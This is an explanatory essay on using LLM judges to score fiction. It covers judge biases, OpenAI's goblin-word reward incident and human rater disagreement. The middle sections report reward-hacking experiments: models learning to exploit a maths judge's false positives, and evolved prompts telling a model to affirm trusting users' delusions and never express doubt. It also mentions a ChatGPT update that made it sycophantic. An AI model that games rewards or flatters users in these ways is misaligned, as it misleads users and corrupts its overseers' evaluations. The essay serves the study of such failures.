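Models from other companies also reward surface features, though not always the same ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. The four judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o was nearly neutral in the main test. A judge from another company may therefore avoid one bias but introduce another, so its response to ornate nonsense has to be tested directly.

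### Why the judges' taste does not establish the cause

If GPT-5 writes incoherent images and GPT models overrate them, one possible explanation is that GPT-5 was rewarded by an LLM judge during training and learned to write what the judge scored highly. Another is that the models learned a mistaken idea of literary style from their training data and apply it both when writing and when judging. Claude's praise for GPT-5's prose is slightly better evidence for the first explanation, since Claude is a different model, but the two companies' models have learned from much of the same public text.

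Another problem is that the 2026 experiment tested GPT-5 and its successors, while Heilig's explanation concerns whatever scored GPT-5's drafts before August 2025. That could have been an older model, an early version of GPT-5 or not a language model at all. Older OpenAI models would have been more relevant to test, but we would still need to know that OpenAI had used them to score the drafts.

Ratings from humans could have produced the same style. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* discusses stories by DeepSeek's R1 and by an experimental OpenAI model trained for fiction. Both models relied heavily on what the blogger Nostalgebraist calls "eyeball kicks", showy phrases that grab attention. Alexander thinks that people with little training probably rated the models' drafts and that many liked phrases that sound profound for half a second. A model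 can easily produce such phrases by memorising a few dozen words such as "echo" and "whisper" and joining something concrete to something abstract.

Alexander has no records of how either model was trained, so this explanation is as much an inference as Heilig's. A similar case among people supports it. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer who describes learning lists of "wow words" for a school exam in which a single essay could decide a pupil's future. Pupils learned to have characters stride purposefully rather than walk. Alexander points out that the examiners, like the pupils, had limited English, and argues that this led to the same kind of writing as the models'.

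Experienced readers may also overrate pseudo-literary nonsense. *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* criticizes a regional winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize as full of nonsensical metaphors. It gives this as a reason to suspect that AI wrote the story, but concedes that people write such metaphors too. The suspicion is unproven, but if the criticism is fair, the prize's judges overlooked or liked the metaphors, whoever wrote them.

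Human approval distorted one of OpenAI's models in another way, according to the company's account quoted by Willison (2025). An update made ChatGPT too eager to agree with users. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping the tendency in check. Flattery is a different fault from incoherent imagery, but the case shows that replacing an LLM judge with human ratings doesn't necessarily prevent reward hacking.

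Imitation is a simpler possible explanation because it doesn't require a faulty reward. A language model first learns by predicting existing text, which includes a lot of ornate prose, some of it bad. When asked for something literary, it may reproduce the most recognisable features of such writing without the thought that connected them. *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, by a researcher at Saarland University, similarly argues that an AI poem in the style of Lord Byron is recognisably Byronic but consists of shallow tropes. If imitation is the main cause, the strange images should be common before the model is trained with any reward.

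The forum post mentioned earlier blames temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. If a word has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

p^(1/T)

If a sensible word has a probability of 90% and an odd one 10% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 raises the odd word's probability to 25%. At 0.5 it falls to about 1%, and at 0 the model always picks the sensible word. A high temperature could therefore keep producing slightly wrong images. The post's author reported that GPT-5-chat, a version for conversation, wrote far less nonsense with the temperature at 0. But the author had changed both the model and the temperature, and GPT-5-chat would not produce more than a few paragraphs, so any of these differences could explain the improvement. Temperature also can't explain why a judge would give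 high scores to nonsense that a person wrote.

### The goblins

OpenAI has documented one case in which a reward changed its models' choice of words. According to *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), the models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming then, but it became much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

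The first clue was that the goblins appeared mostly with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, which instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. If they had come from a fashion spreading on the internet, they would have been distributed more evenly across personalities.

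OpenAI then compared texts with and without creature words that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to texts with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The reward was supposed to favour playfulness, not creatures, but mentioning a goblin was an easy way to be playful.

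OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in texts written without those instructions. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which texts the model wrote during reinforcement learning became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

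A simple model shows how a mild preference can grow in such a loop. Suppose that a share p of a generator's texts contain a goblin. A scorer compares random pairs of texts, and when only one of the two has a goblin, it picks that one with probability q. The winners become the examples for the next round, and the generator reproduces their share of goblins exactly. The new share is then

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

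If p starts at 5% and q is 60%, goblins appear in 25% of texts after ten rounds and in more than half after sixteen. The scorer prefers the text without a goblin in 40% of the mixed pairs, so someone who checked a handful of its decisions could easily miss the preference. OpenAI's training was certainly more complicated, but the same arithmetic applies to any habit that a scorer slightly favours, including incoherent metaphors.

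A single goblin can also be charming, as OpenAI points out. The problem is the repetition, which becomes visible only across many texts. Similarly, Alexander finds much of R1's imagery reasonably meaningful until it appears every three sentences.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins then became less common in GPT-5.4's thinking version. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words. Removing a faulty reward does not remove habits that the model has already learned or that have entered its successor's training data.

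OpenAI calls the scorer a "reward signal" and does not specify whether it was a prompted LLM judge, a reward model trained on people's choices, or something else. Reinforcement learning requires so many scores that the scorer was probably automatic, but a reward model could have learned to favor goblins from human raters. The incident is therefore firm evidence that a reward can accidentally shape a model's imagery, but only weak evidence about LLM judges in particular. It also does not explain the incoherent metaphors, since goblin metaphors usually make sense.

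### Records that could settle the question

The goblin investigation is most useful here as a method that OpenAI could apply to GPT-5's fiction. OpenAI could start with stories from several stages of training and have people mark the incoherent images without knowing which stage each story came from. The table lists the results expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
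|---|---|
| An LLM judge rewarded the images | The judge scored drafts with such images above other drafts for the same prompt, and the images became more common during training on its scores |
| Human raters skimmed | The raters' original choices favoured these drafts, but the same people choose differently when they read slowly |
| A reward model misread the raters | The raters' choices did not favour these drafts, but the reward model's scores did |
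| The model imitated ornate prose | The images were already about as common before any training on rewards |
| The temperature was too high | The same model writes far fewer such images at a lower temperature |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, a model might learn a few bad metaphors by imitation, and a reward might then make them more common. It would be hard to separate these causes using training records alone, because a habit can spread during training on a reward without the reward causing it. Repeating the training without the suspected reward and comparing the results would be a stronger test.

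Repeating GPT-5's training would be extremely expensive, but researchers could run a smaller version with an open model. They would train two copies from the same weights and with the same prompts, one on an LLM judge's scores and the other on the choices of people who had read the stories carefully. If readers who didn't know which copy wrote each story found more incoherent images in the judge-trained copy's work, this would show that an LLM judge's reward can produce the style that Heilig describes. Finding out whether it did so in GPT-5 would still require OpenAI's records.

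## Two experiments on how an optimiser finds a judge's errors

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward only after they had spread. Two experiments from November 2026 examine whether people could find a judge's errors sooner, either before training starts or by reading what an optimiser has learned. One has a model solve mathematics problems and the other has a model answer quiz questions, give advice and build chains of words, so neither uses stories.

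The numbers are therefore weak evidence about fiction, but the process is the same. An optimiser can reinforce a bad habit only if the generator produces it and the judge rewards it. Mathematics problems also have known answers, so researchers can count every wrong answer that a judge accepts, which nobody can do for stories.

### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning described earlier, to train a small model on problems with whole-number answers. An LLM judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. A separate rule-based checker, hidden from the model, recorded when the judge was wrong.

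Earlier studies had found that such judges sometimes accept degenerate answers, which contain no solution at all. Lyu and colleagues took 14 kinds of degenerate answer and asked which one the model would exploit first. They predicted this from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = p × f

p is the share of the starting model's answers that follow a given pattern, and f is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts (its false-positive rate). Each training step has 256 answers, so multiplying exposure by 256 gives the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step.

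Both factors can be measured before training. To find f, the researchers submitted each kind of degenerate answer to the judge for 471 problems. To find p, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting model, about 5% of the number it would write in one training run.

The table shows one of their runs, in which the judge's worst error was not the one the model exploited first.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
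|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting model's answers (p) | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Share the judge wrongly accepts (f) | 61% | 90% |
| Wrongly rewarded answers per step | 3.33 | 1.35 |

The judge accepted pattern B at a far higher rate, but the model wrote pattern A so much more often that A brought more than twice as many rewards. The model began to exploit A at step 60, and B disappeared from its answers.

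Lyu and colleagues carried out 36 main runs with seven judges, and the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest starting frequency in only two. The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so doubling exposure roughly halved the delay.

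In six further runs, including the one in the table, the researchers recorded their predictions before training. They chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions about which one the optimiser would exploit first. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs.

The false-positive rate alone separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones almost as well as exposure does. Given one of each from the runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate 94%. Someone who can examine only the judge will therefore find most of the dangerous errors, but may be wrong about which comes first.

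The experiment doesn't show how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. The original model wrote degenerate answers only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce them, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that included such answers. In most of the main runs, about a quarter of the examples were degenerate. Three runs without degenerate answers in the fine-tuning examples produced no exploitation. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three versions of one small model.

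Wang and colleagues found something similar with longer, open-ended answers. Their model was generally quicker to exploit planted features that already tended to appear in good answers, even when they changed the size of the bonus. The size of the reward therefore only partly explains how quickly a model exploits a feature.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure predicts which error the model exploits first, but a different one may dominate later. In four runs by Lyu and colleagues, the less exposed pattern had the higher false-positive rate, as in the table. In three of these runs, that pattern had replaced the one exploited first by step 300.

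GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average. Early in training, most answers in a group are ordinary, and the pattern that earns rewards fastest becomes more common. Once nearly every answer follows that pattern, the average is the rate at which the judge accepts it. Another pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often and the model still writes it occasionally.

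Fixing one error may also achieve little. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern the model had previously exploited first. The model exploited a different one, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In two other runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the model exploited the same pattern as before.

### Hard problems and accurate judges

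All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. None occurred in the 12 runs on easy problems, which the model had solved in five to seven of eight. The judges were equally strict on both sets, accepting 14.7% of degenerate answers on each.

The difference comes from comparing answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer has the advantage

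A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, which gives an advantage of only 0.7. A degenerate answer accepted on a hard problem is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

Whether training makes a pattern more common also depends on how well the average answer scores. A pattern that the judge accepts 40% of the time does better than a typical answer to a hard problem, so training on hard problems should make it more common. It does worse than a typical answer to an easy problem, so training on easy problems should make it less common. The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, though, so difficulty may not be the only difference between them.

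Story writing may have no equivalent of an easy maths problem, where an honest answer often earns the full reward and a degenerate answer can't score higher. A judge scoring stories out of 100 rarely gives full marks, so a flourish could raise the score of even a competent story.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it that other researchers had trained to check mathematics. The specialised version was right about 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers, against 93.3% for the original. Yet on hard problems, the model learned to exploit the specialised version in all three runs and the original in only one.

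The accuracy test used the model's normal answers, almost none of which were degenerate. On two kinds of degenerate answer, the specialised judge had false-positive rates of 63% and 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original judge. High accuracy does not always hide such errors, since another judge was right 98.5% of the time, accepted almost no degenerate answers, and was never exploited.

Pairwise agreement has the same limitation for a story judge. A judge may agree with readers on 73% of ordinary pairs and still give a high score to a text that merely praises a story. The test would miss this error because it contained no such text.

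### How GEPA evolves a prompt

An audit like this covers only the patterns that someone thought to include. In the second experiment, from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) looked for exploits after an optimiser had found them. They left the model's weights unchanged and evolved its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. Unlike weights, the evolved prompt is in ordinary English, which people can read.

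They used GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts, starting with a single simple one. In each round, it chooses a prompt from the pool, and a model follows that prompt on a small batch of tasks (ten in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment).

A second model then reads the prompt, the answers and their scores, considers which instructions helped, and writes a revised prompt. This step is called reflection. If the revision scores higher on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

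GEPA chooses which prompt to revise using scores on individual validation tasks rather than the average. It considers only prompts with the best score on at least one task, and excludes any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. It then picks one of the rest at random, giving more weight to prompts that lead on more tasks. *StorySpark* similarly compared premises on three scores separately.

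Suppose three writing prompts receive these scores from a judge:

| Prompt | Ghost story | Comedy | Love story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

GEPA would revise B two-thirds of the time and C one-third. It would not revise A, which does not lead on anything, although it would return A if the search ended now. This lets the search build on what B and C do well instead of repeatedly refining the same all-round prompt.

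Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on four tasks, including fact-checking and following instructions. It raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the best prompt so far. With an imperfect judge, though, the rule could preserve a prompt that exploits the judge's errors. If prompt C led on love stories only because the judge overrated sentimental endings, GEPA would keep revising it.

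### Exploits written in plain English

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with deliberate flaws. In each, GEPA optimised for a proxy reward, and the researchers separately measured a "true reward" that represented what they actually wanted.

The first experiment used multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy reward was higher for the hinted answer, while the true reward was always higher for the correct one.

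In the second experiment, simulated users asked about delusional ideas, such as the belief that new streetlights were secretly watching them. Notes on past conversations showed whether each user trusted AI or was sceptical of it. The proxy rewarded agreement with trusting users, whereas the true reward favoured a sensible, sympathetic correction for everyone.

In the third task, the model linked two words through common phrases and then had to criticise the chain it had made. An LLM judge read the whole response, including the criticism, so admitting a weakness could lower the score. For the true reward, a judge scored the chain without the commentary, and the model also got credit for honest criticism. This task is the closest to the QDAIF texts that praised a story, because in both cases a text's comments on itself affect its score.

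The table shows the published prompts with the highest proxy reward. Both rewards run from 0 to 1, and the last column counts only the cases where the exploit was possible.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with hints (six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Advice to trusting and sceptical users | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

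These are extreme cases from environments designed to be exploited, so the size of the gaps doesn't generalise to other environments. In the first environment, for example, a model that follows every wrong hint can't have a true reward above 0.5. It matters more whether someone reading the prompts could have seen the problem.

The word-chain prompt includes the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." The advice prompt instructs the model to sort users by how much they trust AI and never to debunk the beliefs of those who trust it.

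Biddulph and Carroll compared such prompts with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same rewards. An LLM checked both for statements of the exploit, and its verdicts matched those of two human annotators 91% of the time. In all three environments, these statements were more common in prompts that caused frequent exploitation than in the reasoning of trained models that exploited the reward about as much.

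The difference was greatest for word chains, where 93% of the relevant checks found the exploit in the prompt and only 1% found it in the trained models' reasoning. For advice, the trained models' reasoning revealed the exploit about 45% of the time. A second LLM, which recognised mentions of the exploit more readily, gave verdicts that suggest a figure nearer 75%, so the size of the gap for advice is uncertain.

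*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph, 2026), a post about an earlier version of the work, gives an intuitive reason for the result. GEPA can change the model's behaviour only through the prompt, so the prompt has to contain whatever the search has learned. A model trained by reinforcement learning can store a habit in its weights and use it without mentioning it. The researchers chose exploits simple enough to need no written reasoning, and they don't expect the same advantage for complicated ones.

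The 93% figure also comes from runs in which the researchers told the second model to look for exploits and write them into the prompt. Without that instruction, the models seemed to avoid suggesting exploits, and only one run on word chains produced frequent exploitation. Checks found the exploit in that run's prompts 32% of the time. For the questions with hints, the instruction made almost no difference.

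### Removing the exploit from the prompt

Because the exploit is a piece of text, an editor can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll told an LLM what the exploit was and instructed it to remove the exploit and keep everything else. In all three environments, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model used the exploit less often.

In one advice prompt, the edit removed the instructions to sort users and agree with the trusting ones. It kept the instructions to show empathy, explain the lack of evidence and recommend professional help, and these now applied to all users.

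The table gives the averages for word chains, including a second version of the edit in which the LLM received only a general definition of reward hacking.

| Prompt | True reward | Exploit used |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved by GEPA | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% |

The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two environments. It failed here because the LLM had no information that users had asked for criticism, so it accepted an instruction to leave criticism out. An editor of a writing prompt would similarly need information about what readers want, since "avoid dialogue" might be an exploit or a reasonable request.

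Some edited prompts still encouraged the exploit indirectly. One told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such leftovers, but harmless-looking text can have surprising effects. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to find a prompt that made a model worse at mathematics. The prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and reduced the share of correct answers from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with a placeholder copied from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

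### Auditing a story generator

No published experiment has applied either method to fiction, so the following are hypotheses. The first is that a stock flourish the generator already uses often, and the judge slightly overrates, will spread before a rarer one that the judge badly overrates.

The simple model of the goblins' spread makes the same prediction. If a share p of stories has a certain habit, and the judge picks the story with the habit in a share q of mixed pairs, then each round raises the share by

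increase = p × (1 − p) × (2q − 1)

This is close to exposure, which is how common the habit is multiplied by how strongly the judge favours it, but with an extra factor because a habit already in every story can't spread further. Suppose readers are indifferent to two habits, so any preference the judge shows is an error.

| Habit | Share at start | Judge picks it in mixed pairs | Increase in first round | Share after nine rounds |
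|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending on a neat moral | 40% | 55% | 2.4 points | 62% |
| Incoherent metaphor | 0.5% | 95% | 0.4 points | 79% |

The moral gains more at first, even though the judge hardly favours it, and the metaphor overtakes it later. The later rounds resemble the takeovers that Lyu and colleagues observed. However, the calculation assumes a very large number of stories. In a batch of 100, there is a 61% chance that no story contains the metaphor, in which case the judge can't reward it.

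An audit before training could follow the same steps. People would read a sample of the generator's stories, list its recurring habits and count them. They would then prepare pairs of stories that differ in only one habit, and have the judge and a group of readers choose between them without seeing each other's answers. Common habits that the judge favours more than readers do would need attention first.

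A second hypothesis is that an evolved writing prompt will contain instructions that raise the judge's scores without improving the stories for readers. "Put a striking image in every paragraph" may be one of these, while "Give the woman a reason for keeping the book" probably helps readers. To check, one could remove the instruction about images, generate new stories, and have the judge and readers rate both the old and new ones. If the judge's scores fall and readers' ratings don't, the instruction was helping only the score.

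Long prompts make this laborious, but Biddulph and Carroll found that an LLM could often cut their prompts to less than half the length. The shorter prompts kept at least 95% of the proxy reward and still stated the exploit, so an editor would have fewer instructions to test. The researchers also showed GEPA example answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which raised GEPA's proxy reward on word chains. The same technique might turn some of the habits in a trained story generator's weights into readable instructions.

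Reading the prompt that GEPA produces can miss a behaviour the judge rewards if the model already behaves that way, because no instruction is needed to produce it. This happened in an early version of the word-chain task, where the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt said. Similarly, a generator that already ends most of its stories with a neat moral could keep doing so under a prompt that never mentions morals. An exposure audit is best at finding this kind of habit, so the two methods would work better together than separately.

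Both experiments depend on knowing when the judge is wrong, but matters of taste have no correct answers to check against. One substitute is to compare the judge that supplies the reward with a stronger judge from another model family, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. It tracks the gap between their scores during training, as well as the share of requirements that the first judge credits and the stronger one rejects. Only a widening gap counts as a warning, so a constant difference in strictness doesn't matter.

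But the stronger judge can also be wrong. If both judges overrate ornate prose, and training makes the stories more ornate, both scores will rise and the gap between them may never widen. Readers can reveal this shared error, but their tastes differ. Some like a neat moral, and by their standards a high score for one may not be an error. Researchers therefore have to decide whose judgment to use before they can count false positives in fiction.

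## Which readers count as the human standard

Whether an LLM judge diverges from human preferences can depend on which readers evaluate the stories. Experts have preferred stories written by people, while ordinary readers have preferred those written by AI, which LLM judges also ranked higher.

### Experts and ordinary readers

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) collected stories of up to five sentences from 60 people and 60 language models. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. The human writers were UK residents who did not write professionally. Removing stories that were too short or too long left 431.

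Three groups then rated the stories' creativity on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The two experts were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. They rated all 431 stories, as did Claude, Gemini and GPT-4. The 96 ordinary readers rated 273 of the stories, with five readers per story. All three groups also guessed whether a person or an AI had written each story they read.

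| Raters | Human stories | AI stories | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Ordinary readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

A search guided by these LLM judges would probably have favoured the kind of story that ordinary readers rated highly and experts didn't.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also found that experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed from that of other stories using the same three words. Ordinary readers and LLM judges gave such stories lower ratings. For both of these groups, the best predictor of a high rating was the number of different words in the story, and the AI stories were longer.

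Besides training, the number of stories each person read may help explain the difference. The experts read all 431 stories, while an ordinary reader rated about 14 on average. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurs 33 times in the AI stories, a repetition that is easier to notice in the whole set than in a sample of 14. Ordinary readers might have become less generous if they had read as many stories as the experts.

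The experts also recognised nearly all the AI stories, so a dislike of AI writing could have lowered their ratings even without labels. But recognition doesn't always lower ratings, since ordinary readers usually recognised the AI stories too and still rated them as more creative.

A creativity rating doesn't necessarily measure enjoyment. When ordinary readers explained how they had guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each story, they often described the AI stories as wordy, convoluted or hard to read, and the human ones as more enjoyable. A judge that perfectly predicted these readers' creativity ratings could still choose stories they enjoyed less.

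Ismayilzada and colleagues describe an earlier study, from 2023, that compared language models with more accomplished writers. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had experts assess published fiction alongside stories that models had written from the same plots, and the models fell well short. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither shows how large the gap is today.

### What six stories can show

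A much larger group of ordinary readers took part in *Bot or not*, a study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in 2026 in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told some readers that the author was a person and the rest that it was an AI, and what they said was not always true.

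Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). They also rated stories about 3% higher when they believed a person had written them. An earlier version of the study, with 1,498 readers, found the same pattern.

About 280 people read each story, enough to measure its average rating precisely. But the comparison between human and AI writing uses only three stories of each kind, so a different choice of human authors could have reversed the result, and adding readers would not solve this problem. Even if neither kind were better in general and each matchup were a coin toss, the AI stories would beat the human stories on all three themes one time in eight.

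The effect of the labels is better supported. Readers saw the same texts under different labels, so differences in quality between the stories can't explain it. However, six stories are too few to show how much the effect varies between kinds of fiction.

In two further experiments, 905 people each read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and tried to identify the human author. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If the two groups were about the same size, chance would typically shift each figure by two or three points, so 40% is clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. Those readers probably noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion. The gap between the experiments also suggests that the results depend on the particular stories used.

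Readers who said they knew a lot about AI were better at identifying a story's author, but those who said they knew a lot about literature were not. Literary expertise may still affect taste, since identifying an author and judging a story are different skills. The experts' 94% success rate in the five-sentence study isn't directly comparable with these results, because those stories were much more formulaic and the experts read hundreds of them.

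Marketplace's December radio episode *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) covers the same Villanova study, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

Other tests with ordinary readers have had mixed results. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports a blind test run by the novelist Mark Lawrence, in which 964 people voted on eight stories. The AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones, and one of them came first. By contrast, researchers writing in Down To Earth describe three experiments in which readers generally found human stories more "transporting", meaning they felt more drawn in. More than 2,000 people took part, but ChatGPT had written only three narratives.

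Sales are another measure of what readers want. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, which found that those with signs of AI writing sold less well. Lower sales don't prove that readers disliked the prose, because books also differ in their covers, marketing and existing audiences. Still, readers who rate a free short story highly might not buy a book like it.

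### Labels sway models more than people

*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tested how much author labels affect people and language models. Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells in 99 ways the same trivial story about a man on a bus. They chose 30 of these, including a sonnet and one in Cockney dialect, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each.

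The raters were 556 people and 13 models. They compared an English translation of Queneau's passage with GPT-4's passage and chose the one that better matched the intended style. Some comparisons had no author labels, some had correct labels, and some had the labels swapped. The table shows how often the raters chose GPT-4's passage.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
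| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Swapped minus correct | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

The labels affected the models' judgments 2.5 times as much as the people's. All 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the effect was 25.8 points, so it wasn't limited to GPT-4's writing.

The original labels named Queneau, so the figure for human raters may partly reflect respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin found a similar effect with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they ran this check only on models. The task also measured how well a passage fitted a style, and a label might affect enjoyment more or less than it affects judgments of style.

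The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes a series of experiments in which telling readers that AI had produced a piece of creative writing lowered their evaluations of it by an average of 6.2%. This can't be compared directly with the 13.7 points above, because the 6.2% is a change in ratings and the 13.7 points are a change in how often people chose a passage.

In an evolutionary run, a generator writes all the stories, so if labelling them as AI-written lowers every rating by the same amount, the same stories win. But the label would distort a comparison with human-written stories. It could also make a judge's scores look too high if the readers knew that the stories came from AI and the judge's prompt didn't mention it. The simplest precaution is to hide who wrote the stories from both the readers and the judge.

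Some authorship labels may be in the story's text. The QDAIF stories that opened with John le Carré's name may have scored highly partly because the name made them look like a human author's work. Nobody has tested this, but removing titles and authors' names before scoring would be easy.

### What the near-zero correlations measured

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports almost no correlation between human judgments and automatic creativity scores from formulas that measure features of a text. The study's LLM judge did somewhat better but had other problems.

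Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each. With authorship hidden, human raters and one LLM judge scored all 200 stories on creativity and ten related qualities, such as surprise and originality.

One of the formulas, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text doesn't appear on the web in identical phrases of five to twelve words. Its correlation with human ratings of creativity was only 0.07. New phrases aren't always interesting, and a story can be original even if its phrases are ordinary. Most of the other correlations between formulas and human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The highest, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and how detailed readers thought a story was.

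For the human-written stories, the LLM judge's creativity scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the readers' ratings. The correlation was 0.31 for detail and 0.01 for surprise. According to the paper's discussion, the judge "completely failed to correlate with human judgments", but seven of the 11 correlations were statistically significant, though weak.

The judge's preference for AI writing was much clearer. Human raters gave human and AI stories similar creativity scores, 3.16 and 3.27. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a perfect 5. A search that started from these AI stories could not use this judge's creativity score to choose between them. A finer scale or direct comparisons might have revealed differences, but the study tested neither.

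LLM judges don't favour AI writing in every task. The 13 models in Haverals and Martin's study showed no such preference when they saw no labels. They compared two passages for a specific style, while Tutone and colleagues' judge scored single stories for broad qualities. The studies also used different models and texts, so it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

The judge seems to have scored creativity differently from the human raters. Their creativity scores were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value, while the judge's were most closely related to detail and had no correlation with surprise. So using the same word in the instructions to readers and to a judge doesn't guarantee that they will apply the same standard.

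### How disagreement limits a judge

A low correlation can also result from disagreement among the human raters. If two readers want different things from a story and rate it differently, no single score can match both of their ratings.

A simple model shows how low the limit can be. Each reader's rating is the sum of a taste shared by everyone and an independent part that is particular to that reader. If ρ is the correlation between two readers' ratings, and a perfect judge knows the shared taste exactly, the judge's correlation with the average rating of k readers is

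r = √(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

If ρ is 0.3 and the ratings follow a bell curve, the earlier formula for pairwise agreement implies that two readers choose the same story 60% of the time. The table shows the best that a judge of shared taste could do.

| Readers whose ratings are averaged | Highest correlation | Highest pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 90% |

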